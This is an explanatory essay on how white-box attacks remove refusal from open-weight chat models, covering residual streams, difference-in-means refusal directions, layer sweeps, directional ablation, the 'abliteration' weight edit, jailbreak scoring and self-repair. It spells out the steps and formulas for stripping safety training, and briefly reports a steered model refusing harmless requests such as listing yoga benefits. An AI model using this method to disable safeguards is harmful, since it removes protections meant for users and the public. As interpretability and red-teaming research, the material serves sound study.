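# Layer selection in white-box attacks on refusal: what one vulnerable layer shows about where safety behaviour is stored

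## What is a layer, and what does it mean to attack one?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to answer questions and follow instructions, after the main training on web text. This later training also teaches it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Anyone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can undo much of this refusal behaviour without retraining the model. One widely studied method starts by choosing a layer. A model passes its input through a few dozen layers in sequence, and researchers and attackers test these one at a time to find the one that gives them the most control over refusal.

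Before concluding that safety training changed the layer where an attack works best, we need to know what a layer contributes and exactly what the test changed and counted.

### From tokens to an answer

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length can range from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes these vectors through its layers, 28 of them in Google's Gemma 7B and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. Activations are the vectors the model computes along the way. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed.

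Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for a pronoun can pick up something from the noun it stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, and the running total is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions like this:

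$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention can use only token $i$ and the tokens before it. The equations leave out some details, such as a rescaling step called layer normalization. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

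Substituting the equations into one another, layer by layer, gives a sum:

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(1)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1}\big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ and $m_i^{(k)}$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$. So the activation "at layer 15" is the token's original vector plus everything that layers 1 to 14 have added. Layer 15 itself has contributed nothing to it yet. Numbering varies, though. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, count from the end of each layer, which makes the same vector number 14. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers, so that layer 16 of 32 sits at 50%.

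Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer deletes it. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) do delete information.

### How a model comes to refuse

After its main training, a model will continue a harmful request as readily as any other text. Developers then change its weights using some mix of supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse replies), the methods listed in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). These methods all work on the model's outputs. In their standard form, they don't specify which layers become responsible for refusing, so researchers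 have to look for those layers.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) draws on earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of the reply. Once a reply has opened with an apology, the rest of the refusal tends to follow. Whether a model refuses therefore depends a good deal on its state just before it produces its first word.

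That state sits on tokens from the chat template, which developers wrap around each request to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The template tokens after the request are a good place to look for a decision about it. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no position before the last token of the request can reflect the whole request. The template tokens are also the same for every request, so if two requests produce different activations there, the difference comes from the requests. Finally, the model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the last template token, so the information that determines the first token must be present there by the final layer.

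Experiments support this. In their summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were deleted. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that safety decisions in a range of models rely heavily on information gathered in the template region, and they argue that jailbreaks exploit this reliance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong, linearly separable safety signals at the assistant marker in models from several developers (Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss).

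Depth matters as well as token position. Mishra and colleagues studied 15 open models, using prompts that one model refused and another answered, and tested whether a score computed from each model's activations tracked that model's own choice. At the last template token, it barely did so below 40% relative depth. The link appeared at around 40–50% and grew stronger towards the last layers. This is evidence of where a decision can be read from the activations, which is weaker than evidence of where changing them would reverse it.

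### Concepts as directions

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the attacks discussed here treat refusal as a direction in that space. If $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length one, the product $\hat{r}^\top x$ measures how far the activation $x$ extends along it. According to the "linear representation hypothesis", a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness has its own direction, and this product measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still lists this among the field's core hypotheses. It works well for many concepts, but nobody has shown that it must hold for all.

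The idea goes back at least to work on word vectors in 2013. In 2023, several groups, including Turner, Zou, Li, Rimsky and their colleagues, began using directions to change what language models did. They compared activations on contrasting inputs, took the difference as the direction of a concept, and shifted the activations along it while the model ran. This method became known as steering.

Early attempts to control refusal had mixed results. Zou's group added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 forum post in which Arditi and colleagues previewed their paper. Rimsky's group could steer a model's multiple-choice answers towards or away from refusal, but could not reliably stop it from refusing in free text. Arditi and colleagues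 then found, in each of 13 chat models, one direction whose removal stopped most refusals.

### Attacking from outside and from inside

Most jailbreaks, or attempts to get past a model's refusals, change only the prompt. The attacker translates the request into a language with little training data, wraps it in fiction, or argues that it is legitimate, without altering the model's weights or computations. White-box access means being able to read and change those weights and the activations they produce. A company keeps this access to itself if it offers the model only through a website or a programming interface, but publishing the weights gives it permanently to everyone who downloads them. An attacker can then run the model on their own machine, where the provider's filters don't apply. Arditi and colleagues note that the attacker can also leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions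 that a provider puts before each conversation.

An intermediate kind of attack uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that breaks refusal, then delivers that string as an ordinary prompt. Preparing the string requires white-box access, but the attack does not modify the model's internals.

Before layer attacks, people could already get models that did not refuse harmful requests. By 2024 other groups had shown that a little extra training on harmful examples cheaply removes refusal from an open-weight model, and for every model that Arditi and colleagues studied, the developer had also published a version without safety training. They gave both facts as reasons to think their method added no new risk. The method is more interesting scientifically, because removing one direction tests a specific claim about how refusal works, whereas extra training changes weights throughout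 the model and reveals little about the mechanism.

### Four meanings of "the vulnerable layer"

Suppose a team reports that layer 14 of some model is where refusal is vulnerable. That could mean any of the following.

| Term | What it is | How researchers identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Source layer | The layer from whose activations they compute a direction | Compute a candidate direction at each layer and keep the one that works best |
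| Intervention layer | A layer at which they change activations while the model runs | They choose it: it can be one layer, several, or all of them |
| Peak layer | The layer at which a given disturbance most often turns refusal into compliance | Apply the same disturbance at each layer in turn and compare the results |
| Layers that store the behaviour | The layers whose weights carry what safety training taught | Change, restore or swap the weights themselves and see whether refusal goes or returns |

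The source and intervention layers can differ, as they did when Arditi and colleagues stopped refusal by taking a direction from one layer and removing it at every layer and every token. To cause refusal, they added the direction at the source layer alone. Removing a single direction at every layer is possible because all layers add to the same stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) makes the general point that a direction computed at one layer can be treated as a direction in the whole stream.

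Evidence for one of the four is not evidence for another. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so a signal can be clearest at one layer and easiest to disrupt at a second, while the weights that produce it sit in several others. Suppose layers 8 to 12 each add part of a refusal signal. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests might be sharpest at layer 15, which would make that the source layer. A disturbance might do most damage at layer 13, just before later attention heads copy the signal to the end of the prompt. Someone who looked for safety training in the weights of layers 13 and 15 would miss the layers that made the signal. *Weight Patching* (2026), a paper on tracing behaviour to parts of a model, likewise analyses activations and parameters separately, using the residual stream as the common frame for both.

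### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts on which a judge decides that the attacked model complied. The judge is seldom a person, because a layer sweep (the same test repeated at every layer) can produce thousands of replies.

The cheapest judge is a list of phrases. If a reply contains "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", it counts as a refusal, and otherwise as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used 30 such phrases to label about 215,000 replies at no cost. The method errs in both directions. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the models Mishra and colleagues tested, opens compliant answers with "As an AI", so a phrase list counts them as refusals. The opposite error can be far larger. Mishra and colleagues report an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that phrase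 matching had labelled as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in words that weren't on the list.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the scoring method can distort a result. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the replies of three models in several ways. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that graded the replies for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness gave 2.7%. They also read 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

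Classifiers judge a reply by its content, but they also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that general toxicity filters are a poor fit because a reply can be offensive without answering the request, or dangerous but polite. Purpose-built judges do better. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests, against human labels on 596 replies. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of those it flagged was not harmful, so it tends to inflate attack success rates.

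Gao also tried three small chat models as judges. They found 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, and putting one sentence of refusal before the harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Language models can probably judge better than this, since Gao did not tune the instructions. Mu gave a larger model more structured grading schemes, and the best scheme agreed with human labels on 92% of replies in one test set and 95% in another.

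The number of attempts matters too. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try, 90 independent tries have about a 60% chance of producing at least one. Arditi and colleagues avoided this effect of repeated sampling by always taking the model's most probable next token, which gives one fixed reply per prompt.

The most awkward scoring error in attacks on layers is counting a broken model as a successful attack. Changing activations can stop a model from refusing, but it can also make the model produce gibberish, which phrase matching counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrases. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 50 unaltered requests, phrase matching counted every request as a success, although some of the replies were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. A layer sweep scored this way could peak at the layer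 where the intervention damages the model most. Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, once against a phrase list and once with Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for harmful content. If refusals fall at some layer and the share of harmful replies does not rise to match, the intervention there has probably made the model incoherent or led it to dodge the question.

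## How does a layer sweep find a refusal direction?

Most work on refusal directions copies or modifies a procedure from Arditi and colleagues. They computed a candidate direction at every layer of a chat model, tried each candidate on a small set of prompts, and kept the one that best stopped the model from refusing. They did this for 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

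For each model, the procedure used only 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute the candidate directions, and another 32 of each to choose between them. The harmful requests came from published test sets such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

### One candidate for each layer and token

Take one layer $l$ and one template token $i$ after the user's request. Run the model on every harmful prompt, record the activation at that spot, and average. Then do the same with the harmless prompts. The candidate direction is the difference in means:

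$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The vector $r_i^{(l)}$ points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$.

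Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to a single prompt, such as its topic or length, and keeps whatever the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. That may include refusal, but it may also include a difference in style between AdvBench and Alpaca. The formula doesn't include whether the model refused any of the prompts, so a candidate direction is a guess that researchers have to test by changing the model's activations and observing the effect.

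There are many guesses to test. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Arditi and colleagues tested candidates in two ways. Directional ablation removes from an activation whatever component it has along the candidate:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

Activation addition adds the whole difference vector:

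$$x' = x + r$$

Suppose a layer's activations have two dimensions instead of several thousand, and the mean activation is (5, 6) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8).

If a new harmful request produces the activation (5, 5), its component along the unit vector is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction. Any information at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

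Ablation also changes harmless activations. The harmless average (2, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 along r, and removing it leaves (0.32, −0.24). Ablation moves the harmful average to the same point at this layer, because the two averages differed only along r. Neither average was at that point before. If the model used the harmless component of 2.8 for some ordinary purpose, ablation would disrupt that use, so the procedure has to check for side effects.

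Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, made this objection in general form. Ablation assumes that a value of zero along the direction means no refusal, but typical activations can lie far from zero, and nothing guarantees that zero is meaningful there. Their alternative removes the component and then adds back the average component of harmless prompts. In the example, (5, 5) would become (2.48, 1.64), with a component of 2.8, the same as an average harmless prompt. In one of the models they tested, a recurrent network named Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain ablation produced nonsense, while their method produced fluent text. That model isn't a transformer, though, and ablation left the output of most transformers coherent.

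Adding r, which is (3, 4), to the harmless average of (2, 2) gives the harmful average of (5, 6), so addition pushes the model towards refusal. Subtracting r might also stop refusal, since it moves an average harmful activation to the harmless average. But it would also move a harmless activation of (2, 2) to (−1, −2), past anything the model normally produces. Arditi and colleagues preferred ablation for removing refusal partly because subtraction disturbed the model more on harmless text.

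Ablation removed each candidate direction at every layer and token position, before both attention and the MLP, while addition applied it only at its source layer. A candidate "from layer 14" was therefore read at layer 14 but removed everywhere.

### Scoring the candidates

Generating and judging full replies for 160 candidates, each on dozens of prompts, would take a long time. Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut that needs only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. For each model they listed the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "I" (as in "I cannot") or "As" (as in "As an AI"). Call this set $R$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$. The refusal metric is the log-odds that the reply starts with one of these tokens:

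$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A value of 0 means a refusal opening is as likely as not. A probability of 90% gives about 2.2, and 1% gives about −4.6.

Each candidate then received three scores.

| What the score checks | Intervention | Prompts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does removing the direction stop refusal? | Ablation at every layer | Harmful | The lowest average refusal metric wins |
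| Does adding it cause refusal? | Addition at the source layer | Harmless | The average refusal metric must be above 0 |
| Does removing it leave harmless behaviour alone? | Ablation at every layer | Harmless | The average KL divergence must be below 0.1 |

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token without ablation and $q$ is the distribution with it, the divergence is

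$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

which is zero when the two are the same.

Only the removal test ranks the candidates. The other tests filter out candidates that would rank highly for the wrong reason. An ablation that reduces the model to gibberish also lowers the refusal metric, but it fails the KL divergence test because it changes the model's answers to harmless prompts. Refusal might also depend on a direction that doesn't trigger it. Removing such a direction could stop refusal, but adding it to harmless prompts would not make the model refuse.

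A further rule excludes every candidate from the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, the residual stream encodes which particular words are likely to come next, so a direction found there might only represent the token "I". Removing it would stop the model from saying "I cannot" and lower the refusal metric without changing whatever led the model to refuse. Arditi and colleagues wanted a direction for something more abstract than a word. They later checked that they had found one by asking the altered models to write standard refusal sentences. The models could still write them, so the ablation had not just blocked the words.

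The refusal metric can misjudge replies in both directions, as phrase lists do. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, point out that "I can do that!" opens with a refusal token and "Here's why I cannot help" does not. They designed a selection method that starts from the same kind of candidates but doesn't use the model's words. Instead, it uses activations from the layers where harmful and harmless prompts produce the least similar ones. At those layers, removing a good candidate should make the activations for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless prompts, and adding it should do the reverse. They measure the resemblance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths.

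Siu and colleagues ran this method and the original one on eight models. The original found a usable direction in seven of them. The two methods picked the same layer in four of those seven and neighbouring layers in the other three. This suggests that the refusal metric, though crude, doesn't determine which layer is picked. The comparison is a weaker test of the rest of the procedure, because both methods computed candidates from differences in means, applied the same limit on KL divergence, and left out the last fifth of the layers.

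The filters can matter more than the ranking. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) plotted the scores of all the candidates in Qwen 2.5 7B and found that only one passed the filters. In Gemma 2 27B, the eighth model in the *COSMIC* comparison, the original procedure found none. When only one candidate passes, as in Qwen, the chosen layer is "best" only in the sense that every other candidate failed.

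### The layers it chose

Arditi and colleagues published the layer and token selected for each model. They number layers from 0, so a direction "at layer 14" comes from activations that have already passed through 14 layers. They count tokens backward from the reply, so token −1 is the last token before it and token −5 is the fifth-to-last.

| Model | Source layer | Number of layers | Relative depth | Token |
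|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 63% | −1 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 53% | −1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 | 40 | 58% | −1 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 78% | −1 |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 63% | −5 |
| Yi 34B | 35 | 60 | 58% | −1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 56% | −2 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 50% | −1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 44% | −1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 | 40 | 65% | −1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 26% | −1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 38% | −5 |
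| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 80 | 31% | −5 |

Eight of the 13 chosen layers lie between 50% and 65% of the way through their models, but the full range is wide. The chosen layers in Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B are 41 apart, although both models have 80 layers.

Qwen 72B has 80 layers, so the rule against the last fifth excludes layer 64 and everything after it. The selected layer, 62, was the second-to-last one eligible. The table doesn't show whether an excluded layer would have scored better, or whether a direction from such a layer would have been more than a preference for certain words.

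A table that lists only the selected layers also omits how close the other layers' scores were. If layers 12, 13 and 14 of some model score almost alike, a different sample of 32 prompts could change which one is selected. A little evidence suggests that the choice is more stable than that. Siu and colleagues re-ran the original procedure with larger samples of prompts on eight models, including Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B, and for those two it chose the same layer and token as before.

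A sweep's result depends on what it varies. The original version varies only the source layer when it tests removal. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, varied the source and intervention layers together, taking a direction from the input of one layer and removing it only there. Instead of using the first-token shortcut, they judged full replies with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, and chose the layer with the highest attack success rate. The component counts they report imply that the chosen layers were 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 19 of 36 in Qwen3 4B, 14 of 32 in Phi-4-mini and 17 of 40 in Mistral Small 3.2.

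These layers all lie between 42% and 53% relative depth, a much narrower band than in the original table, though four models are too few to tell whether the method or the choice of models made the difference. The peak success rates are probably a little too high, because each layer was chosen by its score on the test prompts themselves, and some of the best layer's advantage may be luck.

### What happened to refusal

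Arditi and colleagues then tested each model's chosen direction on prompts they had not used to select it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set. After directional ablation, refusals dropped sharply in all 13 models and unsafe answers became common. When the researchers instead added the direction to the activations on 100 harmless requests, refusals increased, and one model declined on ethical grounds to list the health benefits of yoga.

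The two results support each other. A change that only stops refusal could work by damaging the model, since a behaviour can be broken in many ways. Damage is a less plausible explanation for the model refusing requests it would normally answer and giving moral reasons.

For a comparison with other jailbreaks, they made the ablation permanent. Instead of editing activations while the model ran, they edited every matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream:

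$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

No matrix can then write along $\hat{r}$, which has the same effect as removing the direction after each write. This version of the method later became popular as "abliteration".

They tested the edited models on HarmBench, with and without the default system prompt that comes with each model.

| Model | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without system prompt |
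|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For the Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference, and the edit did about as well as GCG, an attack that searches for a separate jailbreak string for each request. The system prompt mattered much more for the Llama-2 models. With the same weight edit, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests when it had no system prompt and 22.6% when it had one.

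Llama-2's default prompt is long and tells the model not to give harmful, unethical or dangerous answers, while Qwen's contains no such instruction. The edit plausibly removed Llama-2's own tendency to refuse but left it able to follow an instruction to refuse. The prompt offers no protection against an attacker, who can leave it out, but its effect matters for the claim that refusal depends on one direction, because Llama-2, at least, can still reach a refusal another way after that direction is removed from the whole model.

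Later groups have reproduced the main effect in newer models. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the procedure with a larger set of prompts on seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Before ablation, attack success on JailbreakBench was between 0.3% and 9.1%. Afterwards it was between 53% and 80%, as scored by a language model trained to judge how harmful a reply is. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest result, and the other six were all above 68%.

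### What else changed

If the chosen direction represented only refusal, the edited models would be as capable as before. Arditi and colleagues tested this with MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). For the largest model in each of the five families, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, and some rose.

The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception and checks whether the model repeats it. Scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the five largest. This may be partly because many of the questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a cautious model would decline to go along with the premise.

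Researchers have found the drop again each time they have looked for it. Siu and colleagues found losses of 1.4 to 8.0 points in the seven models where the original method worked, and Wollschläger and colleagues found losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points in theirs. Gemma 2 9B's score, for example, fell from 61.1 to 52.8, while its scores on the three capability tests stayed the same or rose slightly.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that some of this loss is avoidable. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train models, to find directions, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. They worked at the layer that the original procedure had chosen in each model. Removing their direction gave about the same attack success, but the loss on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. So a good part of the damage came from how difference in means picks a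 direction, and was not necessary for removing refusal. In the invented example, (3, 4) is only roughly the right direction, and some of the information along it is unrelated to refusal.

Other changes don't show up in capability scores. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and edited models from two families on 21,600 decisions. In both families, the edited models were more optimistic, gave wordier justifications for their choices, and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Worse instruction-following did not explain these shifts. However, the models' stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other.

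The filter on KL divergence could easily miss changes like these, because it only measures changes in the probabilities for the first token of the reply, on 32 harmless prompts. An edit that makes a model's advice more optimistic three sentences into the reply would pass.

### How much the authors claimed

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their procedure relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best way to extract a direction. They called the paper an "existence proof". It shows that each of the 13 models has at least one such direction, but not how many others there are or whether the selected layer is special or merely adequate. They also warned that the result might not extend to untested models, especially larger ones and the leading companies' proprietary models. The results on newer open-weight models have since partly addressed this concern, but these models are also much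 smaller than the largest ones in use.

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the vector. Arditi and colleagues said that they did not know what the vector represents, and that it could stand for harm, danger, or something that has no human name. The direction may also differ between kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, and the directions for unsafe requests differed from those for requests beyond the model's abilities.

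## Why can a direction read from one layer remove refusal throughout the model?

In Gemma 7B, Arditi and colleagues selected a direction from layer 14, and removing it at all 28 layers stopped most refusals. A direction measured at layer 14 is relevant to what layers 5 and 20 do because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

### Many layers write to one stream

Since an activation is a sum of what earlier layers have added to the token's original vector, its component along the refusal direction is a sum too:

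$$\hat{r}^\top x_i^{(l)} = \hat{r}^\top x_i^{(1)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1} \hat{r}^\top\big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Each term in the sum is a single number, positive if that layer pushes the activation towards refusal and negative if it pushes the other way.

Later layers can read the running total because attention and the MLP each begin by multiplying the stream by weight matrices, which can respond to the component along one direction and ignore the rest. *Talking Heads* documents this in two language models. In a task that required suppressing certain items in the context, earlier layers wrote the relevant information into a small subspace (the space that a few directions span), and later layers read it.

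Tan's unpublished study, *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, traced the build-up for refusal using three pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as a plan to start a gang and a plan to start a business. Up to layer 3, the component along the refusal direction was the same for both members of a pair. The gap then grew steadily until about layer 12 of 18. The MLPs in layers 6 to 12 wrote most of it, while a few attention layers wrote in the opposite direction. Arditi and colleagues had taken their direction for this model from layer 10, near the end of the build-up.

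Three pairs of prompts are a small sample, but the pattern isn't limited to them. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) compared activations with the refusal direction at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful prompts, the similarity rose from layer to layer up to the source layer.

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that wrote most along the refusal direction, and found that these heads normally attend to the user's request. When they appended an adversarial suffix, a machine-optimised string that breaks refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the direction. A random suffix of the same length left the refusal signal high. So at least one prompt-based attack reduces the same quantity that directional ablation removes, though they tested only one suffix on one model.

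All this fits the hypothesis in the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that a wide range of harmful prompts leads to a single intermediate feature, which is instrumental in refusal. That would explain why a direction averaged over a mixture of harmful requests works for most kinds of request.

### Removing the direction everywhere

A short calculation shows why directional ablation at every layer has the same effect as the permanent weight edit. Let $x$ be the stream just before some matrix $W$ adds its output $Wt$, and suppose that earlier removals have left $x$ with no component along $\hat{r}$. Removing the direction after the addition gives

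$$(x + Wt) - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top(x + Wt) = x + \big(W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W\big)t$$

because $\hat{r}^\top x = 0$. The right-hand side is what the stream contains when the edited matrix does the writing. The argument starts at the token embedding and repeats at each addition, so it holds all the way up.

In Llama-3 8B, the edit changes the token embedding and two output matrices in each of the 32 layers, for a total of 65 matrices. It therefore limits what every layer can write, although the direction came from layer 12 alone.

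Removing a direction from every layer might stop refusal simply by disrupting the model. Leung (2026) tested this in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, using a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, while removing a random direction did not, so the choice of direction matters.

### A toy model with three layers

Different interventions on the same model can lead to different conclusions about it. For example, a model might have three layers that each add 2 units along the refusal direction, and refuse if the final total is 3 or more. Without intervention, the total is 6, so the model refuses.

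| Intervention | Total after layer 1 | Total after layer 2 | Total after layer 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| Delete layer 2's contribution | 2 | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| Erase the direction everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Erase it once, after layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| Erase it once, after layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Complies |

Deleting the contribution of layer 1 or layer 3 would also leave 4, so the model can lose any one layer's contribution and still refuse. Erasing the direction once instead removes everything written so far but nothing written afterwards. If it is erased after layer 1, later layers still add 4 units, which is enough for refusal. If it is erased after layer 2, they add only 2, which is too few.

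All three layers contribute the same amount, yet someone who tested one erasure point at a time would correctly find this model vulnerable after layer 2 and not after layer 1. The result therefore doesn't show that layer 2 contributes more.

The toy model assumes that later writes do not depend on the erased signal, so layer 3 always adds its 2 units. Real layers compute their outputs from the stream, so erasing something early can increase or decrease what later layers write. If layers 2 and 3 wrote only when the signal was already present, an erasure after layer 1 would leave 0 and the model would comply. If layer 3 doubled its output whenever the signal was missing, an erasure after layer 2 would leave 4 and the model would refuse.

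### When later layers compensate

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), McGrath and colleagues found it between the layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured it in GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. Removing the attention heads mainly responsible for this task made a group of backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. As a result, the model's margin for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

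Removing a component can also have little effect even when no backup takes over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score changes by only 0.3x. Refusal could work like this in Gemma 2B, since some of its attention layers write against the refusal direction.

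To test for self-repair, Tan erased the direction at one layer of Gemma 2B and measured it at later layers. The direction tended to return, more strongly when it was erased earlier, and after an erasure at layer 5 it returned to nearly its original size. Tan takes this as evidence of self-repair, but the toy model produces the same pattern without any repair, because later layers still write most of the signal after an early erasure. In Gemma 2B, the MLPs that write most of the signal are in layers 6 to 12, after the layer 5 erasure.

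Prakash and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into thousands of separate features, to find sets of features whose removal stopped Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B from refusing. Many of these features were inactive on the prompts tested (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, but when the researchers removed only the active ones, the attack worked on fewer of the 861 prompts. The number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that suppressing the active features switches on inactive ones, which can then cause refusal.

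The result is harder to interpret because, in Llama, about 97% of the features that switched on did so at the marker that opens the text. Nothing comes before that marker, so its activations can't contain information about the user's request. The features there must have reacted to the intervention itself, so they don't show that a second mechanism recognised the request as harmful.

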